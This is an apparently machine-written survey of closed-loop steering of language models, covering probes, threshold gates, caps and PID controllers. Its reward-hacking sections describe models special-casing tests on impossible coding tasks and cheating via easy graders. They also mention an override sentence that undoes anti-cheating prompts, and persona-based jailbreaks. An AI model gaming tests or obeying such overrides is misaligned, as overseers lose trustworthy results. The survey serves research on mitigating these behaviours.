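# Closed-loop intervention on neural networks using readouts of their internal states

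## What it means to feed a readout back into a network

Closed-loop intervention on a neural network means measuring the network's internal state while it runs and using that measurement to determine how to change its computation. For example, a system might estimate how toxic a half-written reply is becoming and steer the network away from toxic wording, pushing harder as the estimate rises. A thermostat similarly measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off in response. Most of the research concerns large language models. It combines two practices that researchers also pursue separately: reading properties from a network's internal states, and altering those states to change what the network does.

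### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. During a forward pass, the network keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position, which each layer updates in turn. The vector at a given layer and position is called the hidden state, or activation, and has thousands of entries in a large model.

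Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) work on each position separately. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on how these models work internally, describes both kinds as reading from a shared "residual stream" and writing to it by addition. The hidden state at any depth is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) also explains. For example, if a three-number stream starts at (1, 0, 2), attention adds (1, −1, 0), and the MLP adds (0, 0, 1), the next layer receives (2, −1, 3). If someone outside the network adds another vector at this point, the later layers receive it as part of the sum.

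A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes for studying what individual layers contribute. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving the score w·h + b. With w = (0.5, 1, 0.5) and b = −1, the hidden state (2, −1, 3) from above has a score of 1 − 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.62 that the property is present. This score is an example of a readout, which is any quantity computed from hidden states to learn something about them.

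Steering changes the hidden state instead of reading it. It replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction in the space of hidden states and α sets the strength. The method relies on an empirical regularity, summarised in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), that many high-level behaviours, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, correspond to roughly linear directions in the residual stream. Researchers usually obtain v by taking the average hidden state on examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. With v = (0, −1, 1) and α = 2, the hidden state (2, −1, 3) becomes (2, −3, 5). The probe's score is now −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.38. This steering changes the score by α(w·v) = −1 for any starting hidden state.

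### Open loops and closed loops

Control engineering has terms for the parts of a loop that combines a probe with steering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. In a steered network, the probe is the sensor, the rule that turns its score into a steering strength is the controller, and the step that adds the steering vector is the actuator. The system being controlled is the rest of the network's computation, in the later layers and tokens.

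An intervention is closed-loop if it would have differed had the hidden states on the same input been different. A fixed steering vector is open-loop because it stays the same whatever the hidden states are. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) writes the closed-loop alternative as h + α·g(h)·v, where g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current hidden state, either by a hard switch or by a probe. For example, the toy probe gives 0.62 for the hidden state (2, −1, 3) and 0.12 for another input's hidden state, (1, −2, 1). The fixed vector adds (0, −2, 2) to both. The scaled vector adds about (0, −1.24, 1.24) to the first and (0, −0.24, 0.24) to the second.

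A method's name doesn't reliably show whether it feeds back a readout from the current input. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes PID Steering, which builds steering vectors with a PID controller, the standard industrial design that responds to an error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. But the "error" at each layer is the difference between average activations on two sets of training prompts. When the method simply adds the resulting vectors, they are fixed before the user's prompt arrives. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore calls the result effectively open-loop. That seems right, because the feedback is used only to design the vectors and doesn't respond to the current input.

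Nguyen and colleagues list directional ablation among the standard ways of applying a steering vector. It removes a hidden state's component along a unit vector r, so that h becomes h − r(r·h). With r = (0, 0, 1), this subtracts 3 from the last entry of (2, −1, 3) but only 1 from the last entry of (1, −2, 1). Directional ablation has no trained probe or visible controller, but it still meets the test for a very simple closed loop because the size of the edit depends on a projection measured during the same run.

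The test is looser than an engineer's definition in one respect. FBSwiki reserves "closed loop" for systems connected in a cycle, where each influences the other. A rule that reads layer 12 and writes to layer 15 passes the test, but layer 15 cannot affect layer 12 within the same forward pass. An engineer would call this feedforward control, because the rule measures a disturbance and compensates for it without measuring the result. Whether a true cycle forms depends on how the effects of a write get back to a later read.

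### Four paths back into the network

The shortest route for a readout back into a network runs from one layer to a later one within a single forward pass. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) gives a typical example, a rule that makes a model refuse certain requests. The rule compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a stored condition vector and, if the similarity exceeds a threshold, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. The result of the comparison passes between layers as a yes-or-no flag for each token, held in the graphics processor's memory, and takes effect before the network produces its next token. Activation-LQR, the method of Skifstad and colleagues, instead measures the hidden state at each steered layer and sets each correction by how far the state's projection on a direction falls short of a target. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the measurement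 at one layer includes the effects of corrections at earlier layers. This makes the method feedback in the engineering sense too, with depth in the network taking the place of time.

A loop can also close between tokens, completing one cycle per token. The model carries forward the chosen token and a cache of "keys" and "values", which are vectors that the attention layers store for use at later positions. A vector added after layer 15 changes the cache only for the layers above it, so it can affect later readings from a probe at layer 12 only by changing which tokens the model chooses.

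In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) study a controller of this kind, which decides at each token whether to steer. Their analysis uses a simple model of how alignment with the target changes. A fraction φ of the current alignment carries over to the next token, a steered token adds a fixed amount g, and otherwise the alignment moves back towards its unsteered level, with some noise. Even in this simple model, steering changes the alignment, which affects the next steering decision, and they point out that such loops can oscillate or drift.

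The third path is slower and returns the readout to the model as ordinary text, so no one edits a hidden state directly. In the experiments of *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a model is instructed at the start of a conversation to make a score as high or as low as possible. Each of its turns is a single sentence, and the next user message reports that sentence's score, computed from the model's activations on it. This path also leaves an ambiguity that the faster ones lack, because a model might raise its score just by noticing which sentences did well, without any access to its own activations.

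Training is the slowest path. Here a readout contributes to the reward or error that an optimiser uses to adjust the network's weights. The effect builds up over many training examples and remains after the probe is removed. The loop is closed during training, because different hidden states would have led to a different adjustment. Once training stops, the adjusted weights are the same for every input, so the change is open-loop even though a closed loop produced it.

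### Plug and Play Language Models and their precursors

Using a second system to read and alter a network's hidden state predates the current interest in steering. Gu, Cho and Li (2017), in *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an "actor" to observe and manipulate a translation network's hidden state as it produced each translation, to improve the result on a chosen measure of quality.

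A year later, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did something similar with a probe in *Under the Hood*. They studied the difficulty an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from word to word, has in matching a verb to a distant subject. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network has to retain the information that "estimate" is singular. The researchers paused the network just after the subject and used a probe to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They compared the prediction with the correct answer, adjusted the hidden state to reduce the probe's error, and let the network continue. It rated the correct verb form as more likely in 85.4% of the original test sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense versions of them, up from 70.7%. The edit also spread to unedited parts of the network, and in places its effect on the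 probes grew stronger as the sentence went on. This is good evidence that the network was using the information the probe had found, but weaker evidence that the loop is a practical tool, because the correction relied on the correct label, which isn't available in ordinary use.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, removed that dependence by choosing the goal themselves. They wanted to control the topic and sentiment of text from GPT-2, an early transformer language model, in a version with 345 million parameters, without retraining it. At every token, a small attribute model estimates how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute. For sentiment this is a single-layer classifier on the model's hidden states, with about a thousand parameters; for topics a list of words does the job. The method then computes a gradient, which is the direction in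 which a small change to the cached keys and values would raise the estimate fastest, and shifts the cache that way. If H is the cache, ΔH the shift (zero at the start) and a the attribute, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

where α is the step size and γ sets how far to even out the gradient's length. After three to ten such steps the model runs forward from the altered cache, and the software samples the next token. The edits go to the cache alone because the past affects later predictions only through it. Starting from the words "The potato", a push towards negative sentiment gave a passage calling the potato "a pretty bad idea", and a push towards positive sentiment gave one about a beloved chip recipe.

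Unlike a steering vector scaled by a probe, this loop recomputes the direction of the edit as well as its size. Dathathri and colleagues also gave an early warning that the procedure, left unchecked, quickly produces "fooling examples", which satisfy the classifier but to which the language model assigns very low probability. Because optimising the classifier's score did not keep the text sensible, they added two restraints from outside the loop. One penalises large differences between the next-token predictions of the altered and unaltered models, and the other samples from a blend of the two models' predictions.

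### Monitoring and acting

Serving software, which runs trained models for users, now offers reading and writing a model's internal states as ordinary functions. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the serving engine vLLM with a "passive" mode that only records internal states and an "active" mode that alters them. OrigaMI adds conditional writes, and its compiler rejects any write whose condition does not come from an earlier layer than the write.

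Reading a network's internal states without feeding them back slows it only slightly and rarely changes its output. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% when processing text in offline batches. At most of the points they tapped in a small Qwen model, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical. At the exceptions, such as the queries and keys inside attention at 16-bit precision, recording interfered with an optimisation and so changed the rounding.

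If a passive monitor raises a false alarm or misses a real case, the network still computes what it would have computed without the monitor, apart from rounding. In a closed loop, the same mistake affects the hidden states, which later layers and tokens depend on. FBSwiki lists this among the standard drawbacks of feedback, which feeds sensor noise into the system.

When a loop uses a readout to change the state it measures, a good reading afterward does not by itself show that the intervention worked, even if the probe is accurate. In the toy example, adding (0, −2, 2) to the hidden state lowered the probe's score from 0.5 to −0.5. Adding (−2, 0, 0) would have produced the same score, as would infinitely many other edits. Some of these edits might remove the property, while others might only hide it from the probe.

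## Interventions that switch on when a readout crosses a threshold

The simplest closed loop steers the model only when a readout falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A fixed vector applied to every input, if it is strong enough to make a model refuse dangerous requests, will also make it refuse harmless ones. The threshold is meant to limit steering to the inputs that need it.

### A hard gate on the prompt

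Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a gate that later methods use as a baseline, usually under the name CAST. It has two vectors for each layer. The condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and the behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in this case one that produces refusals. The update is

h ← h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

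where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The function f equals 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories of harm and paired each with a harmless instruction. They used the main direction of variation in the hidden states of the combined set as c. Harmful prompts can score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the layer, so they ran a joint grid search over the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, the chosen rule checks layer 7 and steers if the similarity is below 0.048. Once the condition holds, the software adds v in every later forward pass, so steering stays on for the rest of the reply.

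With the gate, Hermes 2 Pro's refusals on unseen prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3% of 450 harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% of 500 harmless ones. A Qwen 1.5 chat model's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% of the harmful requests and from zero to 2.2% of the harmless ones. Adding the same refusal vector without a condition raised refusals on both sets. Conditions can also be joined with "or", and reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic. The reversal worked better when the permitted topic was very different in meaning from the others.

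### Scaling the push by a probe's output

A yes-or-no gate steers a borderline prompt as strongly as a blatant one. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gate with a logistic probe at every steered layer. Each token's hidden state h becomes (1 − p)h + p·T(h), where p is the probe's output for that token, between 0 and 1, and T is any existing steering method. When T adds λv, the result is h + pλv, which is the probe-scaled steering described in the previous section. DSAS reads and modifies every token's hidden state at the same layer, and the steering weakens when the text becomes harmless again.

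The probes need only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences for training. The words that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each probe on the average hidden state of a whole sentence. They tested the method on prompts written to provoke toxic text. They allowed each method to raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5%, and to lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 3%. In a small Qwen 2.5 model, toxicity was 25.5% without steering, 13.7% with a constant vector, 11.5% with CAST and 8.6% with DSAS scaling the constant vector. In Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), it was 18.5% without steering, 4.5% with the constant vector, 14.1% with CAST and 3.5% with DSAS. Adding a gate therefore doesn't always improve on steering without one. CAST may have done worse on Gemma because its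 gate stayed shut on many toxic contexts.

The probes are trained on sentence averages from an unsteered model, but in use they read single tokens whose hidden states have already been steered at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues answer that a state already pushed towards the harmless region gets a lower score and a weaker push. They also trained the gate and the steering together, with the steering active, and this version did about as well. That is decent evidence that the mismatch between training and use does little harm to toxicity rates, but it doesn't show what the scores of steered states mean.

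### Gates that learn from the outcome

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing method called CLAS. It computes a strength α = w·h + b at each layer and adds αd, where d is a fixed steering direction, without trying to detect a bad state. The strength can take any value, including a negative one. Training adjusts w and b to make completions with the wanted attribute more likely, while the model and the directions stay frozen. A penalty keeps α near the best constant strength, and removing this penalty made the results much worse.

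They were mainly interested in steering several attributes at once, such as the language of a reply and its humour. Across nine models and 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, constant vectors scored 49.6 on a measure that combines both attributes with relevance to the question. Gates trained separately scored 64.8, a plain written instruction scored 72.4, and gates trained jointly scored 82.5. A separately trained gate receives hidden states that the other gates have altered, and its training included no such states. DSAS has much the same mismatch, but here it seems to have lowered the score by about 18 points. This may be because the upstream interventions in DSAS all serve the same goal, while a language gate and a humour gate can interfere with each other.

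Models with jointly trained gates still did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In two Llama models, average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 63.9% with two of these gates and to 41.6% with two constant vectors.

### Gates on single dimensions

All the gates so far control how much of the steering vector v is added to the hidden state, but they add it to every entry. GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, also uses two tests on each entry to determine whether to change it.

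The first test runs once, in advance, and keeps only entries that carry information about the unwanted property. For each entry, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random harmless one (the AUROC). An uninformative entry has an AUROC of 0.5, and with 700 examples of each kind, chance gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.015. They keep an entry only if its estimate is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, which means outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61.

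The second test runs at every token. It models an entry's toxic and harmless values as two bell curves and steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose the toxic values average 2, the harmless ones average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The entry then receives the push only when its value is above 1. If m_sep and m_post are lists of ones and zeros recording which entries pass each test, the full update is

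h ← h + α · g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS.

In Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), with a fixed limit on lost capability, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS plus GAPS. Adding GAPS to CAST produced a smaller improvement, from 3.70% to 2.14%. Across the experiments, most of the gain came from the second test, although with CAST the first test alone did slightly better than the second (2.78% against 3.06%).

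### Caps and floors

A cap does without a separate detector. It measures the projection of the hidden state on a direction v, leaves the state alone if the projection is at or below a limit τ, and otherwise removes exactly the excess. A floor does the reverse:

cap: h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

floor: h ← h + max(0, τ − v·h)v

With τ = 3, the cap lowers a projection of 5 to 3 and leaves a projection of 2 unchanged, while the floor raises 2 to 3 and leaves 5 unchanged. Neither changes the part of h perpendicular to v. The formulas work only if v has length 1. If its length were 2, the cap would turn a projection of 5 into −3 instead of 3.

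A hard gate makes its full edit as soon as the readout crosses the threshold, so of two nearly identical states on either side, one gets the full edit and the other gets none. A cap's edit starts at zero and grows as the readout goes further past the threshold. However, a cap has to detect and steer with the same vector, while CAST can use a different vector for each. A cap therefore works only when the direction that reveals a property also changes it, which is often not the case.

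Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *The Assistant Axis* as "activation capping", but their rule keeps a projection from falling too low, which makes it a floor in the terms above. A floor and a cap are mathematically equivalent, since reversing the signs of v and τ turns one into the other.

### Keeping a model in its Assistant persona

Lu and colleagues wanted to stop chat models from slipping out of the helpful character they are trained to play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and also answer as themselves. They took the average hidden state of the ordinary replies, subtracted the average over the replies fully in a role, and called the difference the Assistant Axis. A high projection on this axis means the model is behaving as it usually does.

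In simulated conversations, the projection stayed high when users wanted help with code or writing. It fell when they disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. To test whether the projection predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues gave the Qwen model a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The model gave harmful answers more often when the projection in the first turn was lower, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlations are only moderate because roles about equally far from the Assistant can behave differently. A demon, for example, complies more often than an angel.

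Constant steering towards the Assistant also reduced harmful answers. Anthropic, several of whose researchers took part, says in its summary that constant steering risks damaging the model's abilities and that capping was meant to interfere less. Lu and colleagues tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in their role-playing data, over different ranges of layers. The best compromise was a floor at the 25th percentile, applied at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping a single layer wasn't enough to be useful.

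Lu and colleagues tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that try to obtain harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.) The same kind of prompt succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the unprotected models, so more than a quarter would still succeed after a 60% cut. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings for their performance on these same measures, which tends to inflate the final figures.

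The rule may also intervene more often than it seems to. The floor, set at the 25th percentile, turned out to be close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies. If those replies spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the floor, and the rule edits much normal behaviour as well as rare excursions. The benchmarks suggest that these edits do little damage, but that doesn't mean the edits are rare.

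Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with the floor in place. In one, the unmodified Qwen model told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the floor, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, though a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

### Capping reward hacking on long coding tasks

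In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) use a cap to mitigate reward hacking, scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose tests contradict one another, so no honest solution can pass. The model can either cheat, for example by writing special cases for the tested inputs, or submit an honest program that fails. The runs are long, with up to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens per run.

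Meek and colleagues built the direction from 24 runs in which the model had cheated. A second model, GLM-5, labelled each sentence-length segment of reasoning as heading towards a hack, declining to hack, or neither. For each of the first two labels, they took the average hidden state of the segments with that label, subtracted the average of the other segments in the same run, and averaged the differences over runs. They scaled the resulting hacking and declining directions to length 1, subtracted the second from the first, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get u.

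The subtraction matters because hacking and declining both tend to happen when the model is about to stop reasoning and act. Suppose the hacking direction were (0.8, 0.6) and the declining direction (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting the second from the first removes the shared first entry and leaves (0, 1.2), which scales to (0, 1). In the real model the separation was incomplete. Moving away from hacking along u still moved the hidden state somewhat towards "about to act", so the intervention probably also encourages the model to finish and submit.

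Before choosing a rule, the researchers looked at projections on u in the run-up to a cheating edit and found them volatile, with sharp peaks. The highest projection in the last stretch of reasoning was a better predictor than the average of whether the next tool call would be a cheating edit. This suggests using a cap, which cuts off peaks and leaves ordinary values alone. A threshold of 3 applied to the average would miss a single token at 10 among nineteen at 0, because their average is only 0.5.

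They applied each rule at layer 35 to every reasoning token, on 30 test problems with two runs each. To check capability, they also ran the model on the original versions of the problems, which have correct tests. In the table, lower caps and more negative additions are stronger interventions.

| Intervention along u | Cheated on impossible tasks | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
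| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Add −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Add −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

Both methods nearly eliminated cheating. The results don't show that a cap does less collateral damage than a constant push, although Meek and colleagues give three sensible reasons to expect this: a cap makes smaller edits, edits fewer tokens, and limits how far the hidden state can stray along u. With 60 runs per row, the 90% interval around a solve rate of 75% runs from 65% to 83%, which covers every solve rate in the table. The best overall result came from a constant addition along a different vector, found by optimisation: no cheating, 92% honest submissions and 82% of original tasks solved.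 A cap along a similarly optimised vector gave the lowest solve rate in the study, 63%. The study provides strong evidence that capping reduces cheating, but the case for preferring it to a small constant push is still mostly theoretical.

Putting written principles against cheating in the prompt worked about as well as the cap, with a 2% cheating rate and a 77% solve rate. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and they showed that adding one sentence telling the model to disregard such rules undid most of the benefit. They did not report the same attack against a capped model, so it is unclear how much more robust the cap would be.

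### When most interventions are mistakes

Gates and caps share a problem with medical screening. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and that a gate fires on 99% of bad inputs and only 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are bad and the gate catches 99 of them. It also fires on 999 of the 99,900 good inputs. Of its 1,098 interventions, 99 hit a bad input, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of bad inputs, r the share of them that the gate catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of interventions that are justified is

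rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

To get this share up to one half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

Published evaluations can hide the problem because they use roughly equal numbers of good and bad inputs. CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the same increases would add 64 correct refusals and about 1,400 mistaken ones per 100,000 prompts, or about 22 mistaken refusals for each correct one. Lee and colleagues also chose their thresholds on data with one harmless prompt for every harmful one, and a threshold that is best at that ratio will usually trigger too often when harmful prompts are rare.

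GAPS has the same assumption built into its formula, because its second test treats the toxic and harmless curves as equally likely beforehand. In the example with averages of 2 and 0, the threshold is therefore 1. If the test were instead set for 1 toxic case in 1,000, the threshold would rise to about 4.5, and the entry would almost never receive a push, even in toxic text, because a single entry isn't informative enough to overcome such odds.

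Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested language-model agents in a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. They scored the models' hidden states for reward hacking and measured how well the score predicted cheating at the next step. In their main set of Qwen runs, cheating followed about 2.5% of steps. The fifth of steps with the highest predicted risk came just before 68% of the cheating. A gate that fired on those steps would catch most cheating, but by the same arithmetic as above, only about 1 firing in 12 would come just before a cheat.

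A better probe would not completely fix this, because a high score may accurately reflect the model's state and still not lead to a bad act. The Qwen variant with the highest average score was not the one that cheated most. Wilhelm and Kao point out that a model inclined to cheat can do so only if it has the opportunity. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word improved the predictions, and adding information about the situation also helped for a broader category of bad actions. Such corrections are easier to fit before a gate goes live, because once it intervenes, nobody observes what the model would have done without it.

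The harm a false alarm does depends on the intervention it triggers. A mistaken refusal ruins a reply, while a cap that trims a projection from 3.1 to 3 may have no visible effect. Scaled gates and caps reduce the harm from many false alarms, but not how often they occur. Latching makes false alarms more harmful because the gate stays on after it fires. If a latching gate checked each of 500 tokens with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, it would fire wrongly in more than 99% of harmless replies. The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one check per prompt can still be far too high when the gate checks every token.

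### Late triggers and thresholds in unfamiliar territory

A gate can respond only to what the hidden state already shows. If it reads the prompt alone, it misses problems that develop later, like the slow drift in the conversations that Lu and colleagues recorded. If it reads each token, it may fire after the model has written half of a harmful sentence, and steering doesn't remove the words already written. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that the start of a sentence can look benign even when harmful content follows. Averaging over recent tokens makes the reading steadier but delays it further. Reacting to single peaks is faster but causes more false alarms, because noise has many chances to cross the threshold in a long text.

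Thresholds also depend on the data used to set them. When Meek and colleagues moved from coding to ordinary written questions, the directions still worked to some extent, but the thresholds and intervention strengths did not carry over. The projections had a different distribution, so the researchers had to set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings. Adding a constant −24 along u, compared with −2 to −8 for code, reduced cheating only from 42% to 28%. Capping along the optimised vector from the coding tasks reduced it to 34%.

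*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second gate for prompts that line up with an unwanted direction but are unlike anything in the data that defined it. An arithmetic problem, for instance, might score as untruthful. The gate measures how close the prompt's hidden state is to the examples used to build the steering, ranks the result against a reference set of familiar prompts, and weakens or disables the steering when the prompt looks too unfamiliar. In the paper's experiments, several earlier methods improved truthfulness but made models substantially worse at general knowledge and arithmetic, while the new method largely preserved both abilities.

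This protects ordinary users from misplaced steering, but it is a risky default for a safety measure. A new kind of attack may look as unfamiliar as a harmless arithmetic problem, and the second gate would switch off steering for both.

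## Controllers that hold a readout at a target value

A setpoint controller compares a readout with a chosen value, the setpoint, and corrects the difference whether the readout is too low or too high. A cap, by contrast, acts only once the readout crosses a limit. Cruise control is a setpoint controller for a car's speed. It also illustrates the standard difficulty, because a car that gets extra throttle only while it is too slow will climb a long hill at slightly less than the chosen speed.

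### Proportional, integral and derivative control

PID Steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, treats the layers of a network as successive moments in time. The error at layer k, written e(k), is the average hidden state on texts with the wanted property minus the average on texts without it. Before each layer, the method adds a push u(k) to the hidden states of the texts that lack the property. In one dimension, with the same constants at every layer, the equation for the error is

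e(k + 1) = a·e(k) − a·u(k) + w

Here a is the share of a difference that remains after a layer. It multiplies the push too, because the push passes through the same layer. The last term, w, is a disturbance that arises because a layer transforms different texts somewhat differently. Suppose a = 0.9 and w = 0.2. Without a push, the error settles at 2, where each layer removes 0.2 and the disturbance adds 0.2 back.

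Proportional control makes the push a multiple of the current error, u = Kp·e, where Kp is the gain. With a gain of 0.5, each layer multiplies the error by 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45 and adds 0.2. The error falls from 2 to 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36, and stays there. This remaining error is called the steady-state error. Holding the error at zero against the disturbance would take a constant push of about 0.22, but a proportional controller doesn't push when the error is zero.

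Raising the gain shrinks this offset but doesn't remove it. With a gain of 1, the error settles at 0.2. Higher gains overcorrect, so the error swings back and forth around its final value, and above a gain of about 2.11 the swings grow. With a gain of 2.2, the multiplier is −1.08, so the swings grow by 8% at every layer.

Integral control adds a second push, proportional to the sum of all past errors. That sum can stay positive after the error reaches zero, so it can supply the constant push needed to offset the disturbance. The table compares these controllers, all starting from an error of 2.

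| Layer | Proportional gain 0.5 | Proportional gain 2.2 | Proportional gain 0.5, integral gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −1.96 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −2.30 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2.69 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.39 | −2.70 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 4.21 | −0.01 |

The integral term removes the offset, but it first makes the readout overshoot the target. When the error first drops below zero, the sum of past errors is about 3.4, roughly three times the amount needed to cancel the disturbance. The sum can fall only while the error is negative.

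Derivative control responds to the change in the error since the last step, so it weakens the correction when the error is already falling fast. Its gain needs careful tuning. In this example, a derivative gain of 0.1 reduces the largest overshoot only from 0.61 to 0.58, and a gain of 0.7 increases it to 0.67.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same patterns in a randomly initialised 150-layer network and in a trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Proportional control left a lasting error, the integral term removed it with a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. They also give a proof that the integral term cancels whatever part of the disturbance a push can reach, as long as the gains are small enough. The stated condition is too weak because it limits the sizes of the quantities but not their signs. A layer that reversed differences, with a = −0.9, would satisfy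 it at the gains in the last column, yet the integral term would push the wrong way and the error would grow without limit. Real networks probably avoid this case, since errors at different layers of an unsteered model tend to point in similar directions, but the guarantee depends on that tendency as well as on the gains.

### Whether an error averaged in advance counts as feedback

PID Steering does these calculations on training texts, before any user prompt arrives. In its simpler version, the averages come from an unsteered model, so the pushes do not affect the errors, and the integral is a running sum of fixed vectors. The sequential version steers the model at one layer as it processes the training texts, measures the average error that remains, and uses that error to set the next push.

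Nguyen and colleagues call this design closed-loop, while Skifstad and colleagues call it effectively open-loop. The sequential version closes a loop around the training set, so it corrects for the average side effects of its earlier pushes, but it cannot correct for errors specific to one prompt. If one prompt has an error of 1 and another an error of 3, a push of 2 removes the average error but leaves errors of −1 and 1. A controller that measured each prompt could remove both.

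But fixing the pushes in advance lets developers test the exact vectors they will deploy, and it prevents a bad reading on an unusual prompt from triggering a bad push. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether live measurement is worth its risks.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID Steering by having models continue 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and counting toxic continuations with a classifier. PID Steering reduced the toxic share from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 (8 billion). Mean-AcT, the existing sequential method that PID Steering extends with integral and derivative terms, reduced it to 0.68% and 1.21%. The differences between the two methods are no larger than the spread between runs that the paper reports.

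Skifstad and colleagues ran both methods again on the same kind of test. Toxicity was 0.86% with PID Steering and 0.50% with Mean-AcT in the Gemma model, and 0.70% and 0.72% in the Llama model. Neither method reduced toxicity in Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), where it was 3.26% without steering, 3.52% with PID Steering and 3.64% with Mean-AcT. In both papers, PID Steering removes most toxic continuations from the Gemma and Llama models, but the results give little reason to think that the integral and derivative terms are responsible.

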